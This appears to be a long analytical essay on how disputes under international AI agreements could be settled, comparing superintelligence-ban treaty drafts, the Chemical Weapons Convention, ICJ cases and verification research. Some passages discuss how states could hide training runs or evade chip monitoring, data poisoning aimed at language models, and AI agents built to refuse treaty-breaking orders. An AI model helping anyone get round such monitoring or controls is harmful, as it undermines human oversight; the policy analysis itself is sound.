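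The two presidents met again in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also contrasted the two approaches. Bessent nevertheless told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side had explained how this would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

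A document can bind states even if they do not call it a treaty. In 1994 the ICJ held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, and it went on to decide the case. But the American and Chinese governments do not seem to have published any signed text on AI. A fact sheet from one side and a minister's television interview are poor evidence that both meant to take on legal duties. Neither country has an optional-clause declaration in force. If either had promised to report an incident and then concealed it, the other would have no obvious court to go to.

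The channel could still be useful before a disagreement becomes a legal dispute. A government that notices something alarming in another country's data centres first needs to ask about it and get an answer quickly. But neither government has announced any obligation to answer, so the channel works only if both want to talk at the time. Analysts told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that they expected only modest cooperation. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing.

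France took a different approach by including companies. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, describes building safe, widely available AI as a "common responsibility". Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents and mechanisms for shutting systems down. The call set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

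The Dutch government published the text on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and labelled it a "diplomatic statement", which suggests a political commitment with no legal force. None of the promises that Stanciuc reports concerns disputes, and a signatory that broke one would mainly risk embarrassment. More than half of the signatories are companies, which cannot appear before the ICJ, so even a binding version would need another way to settle disputes involving them.

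UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments on 23 November to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His request is not binding, and there is no text yet that could contain a disputes clause. "Independent oversight" might mean a scientific panel that publishes reports, a team of inspectors, or a tribunal. A panel would be much easier to agree on within a year, especially since Trump had rejected global regulation four days earlier.

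### A draft ban on superintelligence

Advocates of a much stricter agreement have had to think harder about disputes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full treaty text with commentary by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as likely to cause human extinction. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²².

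Under the draft, any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Governments would also have to stop research that makes AI more capable. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring, and an Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign the agreement soon. They outline a possible six-stage route to it, with secure channels between senior American and Chinese officials in the second stage and the agreement in the fourth. In that sequence, the September channel is an early step.

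Under Article XI, a member that suspects another of, for example, hiding a banned training run notifies that member, with copies to the Council and the head of the technical body. The suspected member must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, both counted from the time of the notice. By comparison, the Consular Protocol allowed two months just for agreeing on arbitration or conciliation.

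If B is not satisfied with the answer, it can ask the Council to help decide the matter. The Council must share any relevant information it holds. It may also ask the technical body for more documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend ways to resolve the issue. B can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a site it suspects. If the Council approves the request, A has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, provided A has also approved the inspectors.

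If the Council finds a violation, it may require more monitoring or restrictions, require A to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military strikes.

The short deadlines cover only the exchange between A and B. Article XI sets no deadline for the Council's decision, the stage at which governments would be most tempted to delay.

The Council's membership is a more serious weakness. A challenge inspection needs consensus in the Council, so while the United States and China are its only members, each can block an inspection of its own sites. A finding of violation also needs both votes, because even a simple majority of two members is both of them, and Article XI does not require an accused member to stand aside. The two countries with most of the world's advanced AI development could therefore each block a ruling against themselves,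 which other parties to the treaty could not do.

Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because, they argue, the agreement needs the United States and China above all and can adapt faster if fewer governments have to approve changes. They also expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence agencies, and the draft requires the technical body to pass them everything it learns. This makes it easier to imagine the two governments joining, but each would judge the other's compliance for itself, and the disputes procedure would do little when they disagreed.

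The same Council can amend the agreement by consensus among its members, without the consent of the other parties. A smaller state might join under one set of limits and later be bound by stricter ones it never accepted. It would have a stronger version of the State Department's complaint after Avena, because the text could change, not just the judges' reading of it.

The draft's whistleblower rule comes closest to the consular cases. Under Article X, a state violates the agreement if it mistreats a whistleblower, and the violation goes to the Council under Article XI. As in Avena, the dispute would be about how a state's own officials had treated an individual. But the remedies listed in Article XI are better suited to violations such as secret data centres. Handing over chips would not free an imprisoned whistleblower, and the list includes nothing like the review and reconsideration that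 the ICJ ordered for the Mexican prisoners in Avena.

### The same procedure with fifteen votes

If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of a 2025 book that argues for the same ban, has an almost identical Article XI, with the same deadlines and remedies. But its Executive Council has fifteen members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected from different regions. The council approves challenge inspections and makes nearly all other decisions by majority, and no member has a veto.

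With all fifteen voting, eight votes would be enough to find that the United States or China had broken the treaty. The procedure could therefore hold them to their promises much better than the two-member version, but they would probably find it much less attractive. The United States may respond to repeated rulings against it as it did at the WTO.

The website's draft has no article on reservations, while the Chemical Weapons Convention, which both drafts rely on, forbids reservations to its articles. A state might therefore try to join while excluding Article XI, and the other members would have to argue that the exclusion was incompatible with the treaty's purpose. The omission may be an oversight, since the draft's introduction says that its authors are "not well-versed in international law" and offers the text only as an illustration. Both drafts are better evidence of what campaigners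 think a ban would need than of what governments would sign.

### Force before a ruling

Article XII of both drafts lets a member take Protective Actions when there is "credible evidence" that any state, member or not, is building superintelligence in breach of the main prohibitions, or is about to. The member might sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, it should also be a last resort, after milder measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.

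The acting state must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it end the attack. The other members promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression. Afterwards the Council reviews whether the action was justified. If it was not, the Council can use the same remedies as for any other violation. A member can also raise the misuse of Protective Actions as a dispute under Article XI.

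The Council may recommend Protective Actions, but a member that thinks it has credible evidence can act without a finding or recommendation from the Council. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines in Article XI will persuade states to wait for a ruling, though they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security. Under Article I of the website's version, the disputes procedure is likewise meant to keep unnecessary Protective Actions to a minimum.

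This makes the missing deadline for the Council more dangerous. If B believes that A is weeks from building superintelligence, and A can block a finding, B has little to gain by waiting. The later review would not restrain the strongest members either. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, a two-member Council could condemn the attack only if the United States agreed.

The legal basis is also weak. Both drafts rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have disagreed for decades about whether a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, and training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members can promise one another not to object, but that promise does not bind states outside the agreement, and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

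Neither draft mentions the ICJ in its treaty text, but the Court might still be able to hear a case. A country hit by a strike could sue if it could rely on another treaty or declaration, as Nicaragua did in 1984. The United States might then face a case about Protective Actions even though the agreement has no court clause.

### The chemical weapons model in practice

Both drafts borrow their disputes procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and has 193 parties.

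| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 41 elected members | United States and China at first | 15 members, 5 of them permanent |
| Time to answer a request for clarification | 10 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote to stop it | Needs consensus in the Council | Needs a majority of the Council |
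| Role for the ICJ | If both sides agree | None | None |
| Force against a violator | No provision | Protective Actions | Protective Actions |
| Notice of withdrawal | 90 days | 12 months | 12 months |

Article IX of the convention covers requests for clarification and challenge inspections. The drafts halve the ten-day deadline for answering a request because digital technology moves quickly, and *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that even five days may prove too long. But they weaken the rule on inspections. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 of the 41 Council members vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the two-member version, the United States or China could stop an inspection of itself with its own vote alone.

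Article XIV covers disputes about the convention's meaning or application. Members must consult each other and try to settle the matter by peaceful means of their choice, which may include the ICJ if both sides agree. The Executive Council can help "by whatever means it deems appropriate", such as offering to mediate or recommending a time limit. The convention's organs may also ask the ICJ for a non-binding advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it. These terms are close in substance to Article 29 of the Council of Europe convention, but a stronger institution supports them.

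The notes that accompany the drafts mention the option of going to the ICJ but do not explain why the drafts leave it out. The omission matters little, since two states can always agree to take a dispute there. It is also weak evidence against using a court for AI, because the notes contain no argument about whether a court would work.

Article XII of the convention sets out the penalties. Scher and colleagues describe imposing them as a power of the Executive Council, but under the convention's text the Conference of all the members decides. The Conference can suspend a member's rights, recommend collective measures in serious cases and refer the gravest cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council. The drafts give the power to impose penalties to a much smaller group.

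In October 2021, 45 members used Article IX to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia replied within two days, well inside the deadline, but mostly with questions of its own. A deadline for replying does not guarantee a useful answer, and the drafts' five-day limit would have the same weakness.

No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, although the rules make such inspections hard to block. Governments may fear that an inspection would find nothing and embarrass them, or prompt the other side to demand one in return. The drafts allow up to 20 a year in each country, which assumes governments would behave very differently over AI. They might if they thought the danger was greater and the evidence harder to hide.

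Syria is the best test of the convention's penalties. It joined in 2013, and its forces continued to use chemical weapons. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN-backed team that had been identifying those responsible. The following June, the convention's members voted to have their own organisation do that work. In April 2020 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. The organisation's Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

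The penalty came four years after the attacks and did not make Bashar al-Assad's government comply. Syria began to cooperate properly only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. Still, the members reached a finding and punished Syria over the objections of Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council. They could do so because the Conference decides by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Syria would have kept its vote if the Conference had needed the agreement of both Russia and the United States, as the two-member AI Council would need that of both China and the United States.

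In 2023 Canada and the Netherlands sued Syria at the ICJ under the UN convention against torture, and their complaint included the use of chemical weapons. The torture convention lets one state sue another, while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires both states to agree before a dispute goes to the ICJ. That November the court ordered Syria to prevent torture by its officials. States that want a ruling will apparently bring a case under a less relevant treaty if the obvious one gives them no access to a court.

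### Withdrawing from a superintelligence ban

Neither superintelligence draft has a separate protocol on disputes, so a member that wanted to avoid Article XI would have to leave the whole agreement or exclude the article when it joined.

Article XV applies the "extraordinary events" condition from arms control treaties to withdrawal and requires twelve months' notice. During that year, other members can still use Article XI to raise concerns about the departing state's conduct.

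The departing state must also make itself unable to build dangerous AI, by moving its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment to approved holders abroad or permanently disabling them. Other states may still take Protective Actions against it after it leaves. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. They also mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China each shut down the other's chips.

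A state that obeys these terms would suffer severe losses by leaving. But a government that wants to leave in order to build superintelligence has a strong reason to keep its chips, and one that is willing to give them up has much less reason to leave. The clause would therefore depend on the threat of force in the cases that matter most. The drafters acknowledge this difficulty and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Some governments might also decide not to join because they can see in advance how much they would lose by leaving.

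Countries can withdraw from a treaty over a dispute even when the treaty has no court. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Their treaty was meant to last indefinitely and had a joint commission for questions about compliance, but no court. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. The commission met but did not settle the dispute. The United States withdrew in 2019, partly because nobody had the authority to decide whether Russia was in breach.

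## How AI disputes would differ and which designs could hold

In the consular cases, the facts were mostly public, state officials committed the breaches, and each breach affected one prisoner. A dispute over a secret training run would differ on all three points. The US withdrawal in 2005 is therefore better evidence of how a government reacts to losing than of how well a court could handle AI disputes.

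### From arrests to training runs

Germany and Mexico had evidence readily available when they sued. A prisoner knew whether the police had told him he could contact his consulate, the courts had kept records of his trial, and the United States admitted that it had not informed the LaGrand brothers. A government that trained a banned model would hide the data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. It also reports that the research group Epoch AI located the sites of only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, and it could name the owners of more than three-quarters of the chips, so a determined search by governments would find more.

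Both sides in such a case would have secrets to keep. The accuser may have learned of the site from a spy. The accused will not want inspectors to copy its models or code, which is why Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for methods that check compliance without exposing them. The ICJ has little power over a state that withholds evidence. In its first case between two states, decided in 1949, it asked Britain for naval orders. Britain refused, citing secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion against it.

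The United States was responsible for what its police and state courts did, even though Washington could not control them, because they are part of the state. But private companies train most advanced models. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, sets out the general rule that a state is responsible for a private company's conduct if it instructed, directed or controlled the company, or later adopted the conduct as its own. Otherwise, the state must only take reasonable care that the company does not harm other states. An accused government could therefore blame a rogue company. An AI agreement can remove that defence by making each state responsible for every training run on its territory that exceeds the limit.

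The government would then have to be able to stop the company. This is easier than what Avena required, because a federal government can supervise a handful of developers far more easily than it can change the habits of thousands of police forces and fifty court systems. It may lose this advantage, though. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that more actors could break an agreement as the computing power needed for dangerous abilities falls.

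In an AI dispute, the injured state could also retaliate in kind, which was hardly an option in the consular cases. If a rival breaks a limit on training, the obvious response is to resume training, and a government might well do so. The injured state therefore has less need of a court, but a mistaken accusation could end the whole agreement.

The hardest comparison is how much harm a single breach would do. A court can often repair a missed consular notification by ordering a new hearing, but people can copy a trained model and hide the copies. The closest consular parallel is an execution, which no later judgment can undo. Many breaches of a compute limit would be minor, however. Scher and colleagues deliberately set a low limit of 10²⁴ operations, and they estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, took about four times as many. A tribunal would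 need to distinguish a training run slightly over the limit from an attempt to build something far more capable than any existing system.

### How long a case would take

Suppose states A and B have accepted that limit. An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 1,000 of them would pass the limit in 29 days, and 10,000 would pass it in three days. The 16 chips that the draft allows anyone to keep unmonitored would need five years.

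A court will therefore rarely stop a run that has begun at a large site, but it might still stop the next run or have inspectors secure the model. The more important deadline comes later, when the cheating state gains an advantage that the others can't reverse.

The economist Gan (2026) estimates that deadline in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In the scenario, two countries have paused the development of more capable AI, and one is six months ahead. If the trailing country secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. That time would fall to 8.6 months if it began a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it began after two years, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. The leader would have to discover the programme and respond within that time.

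These figures come from assumptions, some of which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Catching up might not be decisive, because in Gan's calculation the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first once the scheduled pause ends. The figures are still useful for comparing how fast a court works with how fast a cheating country could catch up. The table assumes that A is the country behind and begins cheating two years into the pause.

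| Day | Event | Source of the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A developer in A secretly resumes work | Assumed |
| 60 | B's intelligence service finds the site, and B asks A to explain | Assumed |
| 65 | A's time to answer runs out | Five days, in the Scher draft |
| 66 | B sues and asks for an interim order | Assumed |
| 67 | Interim order, at the fastest pace | One day, as in LaGrand |
| 76 | Interim order, at a slower pace | Ten days, as in India's case against Pakistan |
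| 175 | A draws level with B | 5.7 months, from Gan |
| 513 | Judgment, at Avena's pace | Almost 15 months |
| 914 | Judgment, at LaGrand's pace | Almost 28 months |

A final judgment would come too late under any of Gan's three figures. Even if A began cheating at the start of the pause and B sued the same day, a case as quick as Avena would take 447 days, and A would need only 365.

An interim order could arrive with about three months to spare. But the ICJ was able to act within a day in LaGrand because everyone knew the date of the execution and nobody disputed what would happen. A might tell the judges that its building was for weather forecasting. B would then have to show that the danger was real and urgent, perhaps with evidence that it did not want to reveal. If the judges ordered A to stop, they would have no way to check whether it had.

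Sixty days is also an optimistic estimate of how soon B would find out. In Gan's example, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating at the start of the pause would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme.

### Inspection and the threat to leave

Arms-control treaties mostly do without judges. Each side watches the other and can stop complying if it finds serious cheating. That threat can deter a government even when inspectors would probably miss a violation.

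Gan's payoffs show why. A government gets 2.5 if both sides keep the pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and succeeds, and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and resumes the race. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 per cent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 comes to about 2.5. The threat to resume the race is believable because a government that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting. But as the pause goes on, the time to respond shrinks, and the two sides need more monitoring to keep the chance of catching a cheater in time at 32 per cent. After about 19 months, the monitoring would cost more than they gain from cooperating.

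Even here, a court could help deter cheating if its rulings led other countries to punish the cheat. Suppose sanctions cut the payoff from 1.0 to 0.5 for a government caught in time. The chance of detection needed to deter it would fall to 26 per cent, and with Gan's other numbers the agreement would still be worth keeping after 24 months. The sanctions could come slowly, as long as the government expected them.

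The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows both the success and the failure of arms control without judges. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. After American accusations of Russian cheating became public in 2014, Russia made counter-accusations. Most governments on both sides of the Atlantic and most independent experts believed the Americans, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2019).

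The lack of a court did not prevent broad agreement on the facts, but that agreement did not make Russia give up its missile. A judgment probably would not have done so either, and it would have done nothing about China, which had built many missiles of the same kind and had never joined the treaty. The Cipher Brief's *A Farewell to Arms Control* considers China's absence as important to the American decision to leave as Russia's violations. This is strong evidence for the arms-control view that a treaty between rivals depends mostly on whether each can see what the other is doing and both still want the limits.

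But the threat to leave failed too, because Russia did not return to compliance. Once the United States left in 2019, Russia no longer had any limit to violate. Another Carnegie Endowment (2019) commentary called the violation a serious problem but warned that leaving would be counterproductive without a strategy to focus blame on Russia and unite America's allies. A ruling by an independent tribunal might have helped focus that blame. The United States then left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, 2024). That treaty let its members fly over one another's territory to observe military forces, so the United States had now given up a means of inspection as well as a limit on Russia.

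The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defence think tank, rejects the whole comparison. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapons that governments can count and cap, and that countries are really competing over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent (NIPP, 2026). But inspectors can count some of those inputs. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Dutch company makes all the most advanced lithography machines, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Taiwanese firm makes almost all the advanced logic chips. NIPP's objection is a stronger argument about what a limit on computing power can achieve because, as Finke points out, better data and algorithms would keep making AI more capable under a fixed limit.

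### Making it costly to leave the court

The most direct way to prevent a repeat of the 2005 US withdrawal is to put the disputes clause in the body of the AI agreement and forbid reservations to it. A government could then escape the tribunal only by leaving the whole agreement and giving up its limits on rivals, which the government might value a great deal. The law of the sea convention and the WTO both have compulsory systems of this kind.

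Some governments would refuse to join an agreement with a built-in court. In the example of three states and one court, such an agreement lost the two members that expected to be sued. For AI, those would probably include the United States and China, without which the agreement would have little purpose. A narrower clause might keep them by covering only whether a training run exceeded the limit and whether a state had admitted inspectors, and leaving every other dispute to negotiation. The drafters would also have to resist a general exception for military activities, because a government can call any data centre military.

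A softer design lets a state withdraw from the clause and stay in the agreement, but with fewer benefits. If the Consular Convention had worked this way, the United States might have lost some of its consuls' access to prisoners when Rice sent her letter. The nearest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how a state that violates the treaty can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology. For AI, the paper suggests revoking the licences that chips would need to run, or restricting trade.

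This works only if the other members control something the departing state needs. The United States designs most of the leading AI chips, so it would have little to fear from losing access to them, while a smaller state could lose almost everything. The threat also failed against North Korea, which declared its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003. Many governments still do not recognise that withdrawal. *Treaty-Following AI* also warns that a country that is behind in AI may doubt that the leader will keep sharing promised benefits once the gap between them has grown.

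### How soon a state may leave

Finke recommends a short notice period for withdrawal as part of a plan for how an agreement to limit AI should end, although a long one seems like an obvious improvement given that Rice gave no notice in 2005.

The plan starts from a gap in existing treaties. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specifies when its purpose has been achieved and the treaty should lapse. Their exit rules are mainly for members that want to leave early. An agreement to limit AI needs an end because a permanent limit would mean giving up large benefits, but nobody can yet specify what would make it safe to lift the limit.

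Finke would therefore set a fixed term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on them by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke acknowledges that with a fixed date, developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the last months preparing to race.

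A member could withdraw before the term ends because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke bases that figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members must be free to resume their own work before the outsider catches up. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, but one developer finished a frontier facility in about four, so Finke chooses four. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. China's part in the end of the INF Treaty suggests that the worry about outsiders is realistic.

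The same reasoning applies when the threat comes from a member that cheats. If B must wait out a notice period before it may lawfully resume training, it must discover the cheating sooner by the length of that period. With Gan's catch-up times, the effect is as follows.

| Pause has lasted | A needs to catch up | B must find out within, on 4 months' notice | On 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
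| 0 months | 12 months | 8 months | No time left |
| 12 months | 8.6 months | 4.6 months | No time left |
| 24 months | 5.7 months | 1.7 months | No time left |

The twelve months' notice in the Scher draft would make withdrawal useless as a response to cheating. Long notice also gives the departing state time to prepare. Japan gave two years' notice under the Washington Naval Treaty in 1934, and its navy was designing much larger battleships before the treaty expired.

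An agreement could avoid this conflict by setting separate withdrawal rules for the limits and the tribunal. A state could leave the limits quickly but would remain answerable to the tribunal for what it had done as a member, even if nobody sued until after it left. The European Convention on Human Rights has such a rule, but the Consular Protocol did not. In July 2025 the court in Strasbourg ruled against Russia over its conduct in Ukraine up to September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention.

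The main objection to relying on such a rule is that Russia has ignored the Strasbourg judgment. The rule lets a court issue a ruling but doesn't make the state comply. A state that has left will also stop admitting inspectors, so an AI agreement would need to keep the inspectors' earlier records somewhere that state cannot reach.

### A technical panel with a court behind it

In the timeline, the lack of proof was a bigger problem for B than the speed of the judges. A standing panel of engineers could decide within days whether a run had exceeded the limit. Its finding would bind both states immediately, and a court could later correct it or settle questions of law.

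India and Pakistan agreed to something similar in the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which sends technical differences to a neutral expert and other disputes to a court of arbitration. An expert took almost two years to settle a dispute over an Indian dam, ruling in 2007. From 2016 the two governments disagreed about which body should hear a dispute over two other projects, and eventually proceedings before both ran at once. An AI agreement would have to specify who decides where a case goes. International judges can work quickly when the question is narrow. In 1997 the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg took three weeks to rule on its first application to release a detained ship.

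A panel would need something to examine. Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, a site's use of electricity
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They think each could eventually verify compliance on its own. Governments could probably get around the technical methods now, so the panel would at first depend mainly on people. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise finds that international proposals rely on tools that do not yet exist in a form good enough for governance. This is the best objection to a panel with a five-day deadline.

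The panel would do better at declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could still control those sites and track new chips even if the limit became much stricter. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. At a monitored site, inspectors could cut the power to every chip from one place and check that it stayed off. The ICJ had no comparable means of control when it ordered the United States to keep Walter LaGrand alive.

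For hidden sites, the agreement could make refusing an inspection a breach. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors already treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. The panel would then only have to decide whether A had let the inspectors in, which is much easier to prove than what A had trained.

The technical research does not settle who should appoint such a panel or what should follow from its findings. Koopmanschap and Barten leave institutions out of their analysis, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) leaves out enforcement. If the United States and China each had to approve every member, either could leave the panel empty, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body.

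### Permission to respond

The agreement could let an injured state suspend some of its own duties until the other side complies, as an alternative to waiting for a ruling or leaving the agreement. General international law already allows such countermeasures if they are proportionate, do not involve force and are reversible as far as possible. The WTO's retaliatory tariffs are a precedent. Under a limit on AI training, the injured state might first withhold chips or technical data, and later raise its own limit by as much as the other side had exceeded its own. Such steps would be much less dangerous than the Protective Actions in the superintelligence drafts.

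Resuming AI training is harder to undo than raising a tariff, because a government can't unlearn what it discovers in a training run. It also increases the danger the agreement was meant to reduce. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent when both countries pause and 40 per cent when both race. If B resumed work because of bad intelligence, it would create that danger needlessly.

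A time limit would reduce the risk of a mistake. B could suspend trade in chips as soon as it had evidence, but its permission to do so would lapse after, say, 30 days unless the panel confirmed the breach. B could resume training only if the panel had confirmed the breach or A had refused an inspection. This would give B a reason to bring its evidence to the panel and A a reason to let the inspectors in.

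### Domestic law before ratification

Medellín lost in the US Supreme Court because Congress had passed no statute to carry out the ICJ's judgments. Under an AI agreement, a state's ratification could count only once the state had passed such a statute. The American statute might let federal officials shut down a training run when the panel ordered it, and require the courts to enforce the tribunal's rulings.

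The United States has before passed legislation ahead of ratifying a treaty and made international awards enforceable in its own courts. The Senate approved the Genocide Convention in February 1986 on condition that Congress first pass the necessary criminal law, and the United States ratified it only in November 1988. A 1966 statute requires American courts to enforce monetary awards under the World Bank's convention on investment disputes as if they were final judgments of a state court.

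The Avena record supports this design most directly, because the federal government asked Texas for a review but had no legal power to require one. However, Congress took more than two years to pass the statute for the Genocide Convention, and a similar delay would be serious for AI. A later Congress could also repeal the statute. Such a law helps a government that wants to comply but cannot. It does not make an unwilling government comply, and it would add little in a country whose courts do not act against the government.

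### AI systems that follow the treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building some of the obligations into governments' AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Such an agent would obey its government's instructions except where they would breach a particular treaty. States could write that treaty in far more detail than usual, defining technical terms and setting rules for situations that have not yet arisen, because software can consult a very long text quickly.

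The aim is a promise that other governments can trust with less intrusive inspection. An agent loyal only to its government might break a treaty whenever that seemed useful, and the government could deny having ordered it. Human officials sometimes refuse such work or tell the press, but agents would be less likely to do either. Under the article, each state would be responsible for what its agents do, since it provides the resources they run on and can switch them off, and the agents would not be treated as legal persons.

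An AI agent would have to interpret the treaty before following it. It could apply the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, which are based on the meaning of the words in context, the treaty's purpose and the parties' later practice. But a government could try to distort the record of that practice by flooding the internet with false material. The article cites a pro-Russian network that produced as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. Each side's agents might also prefer whichever defensible reading suited their own government.

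The other approach is to write special rules of interpretation into the treaty and create a tribunal whose decisions all the agents must follow. The Hamburg tribunal is one of the article's models. Human judges would have the final say on what the text means. They would rule on actual incidents and also on hypothetical cases, which would give the agents guidance before a real dispute arose.

Rulings on invented cases would address part of the American complaint about Avena. Governments would learn how the judges read the treaty before any of them had lost a case, and could change the text if they disliked the reading. The article accepts that a tribunal might still move too far from what the parties intended and drive some of them to withdraw, and it mentions the WTO's Appellate Body as a warning.

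The proposal's greatest weakness is that a government could show inspectors its obedient agents and run others in secret. Current agents are also too unreliable for the task, according to the article. It deals mainly with agents deployed by states rather than private companies, although a treaty could require governments to regulate companies' agents too. This is a large gap for a limit on training, because companies do most of the training. The constraint could still be useful if the companies' agents did much of the research, since a developer planning a secret training run would have to do without them or remove the constraint first.

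Courts would still have to decide what unclear terms mean, whether a state had installed the constraint it promised, and whether it was responsible for an agent that it claimed belonged to someone else. They would also have to decide what a state owes after a breach, which an agent that refuses to break a treaty cannot settle. That question divided the United States and Mexico after Avena.
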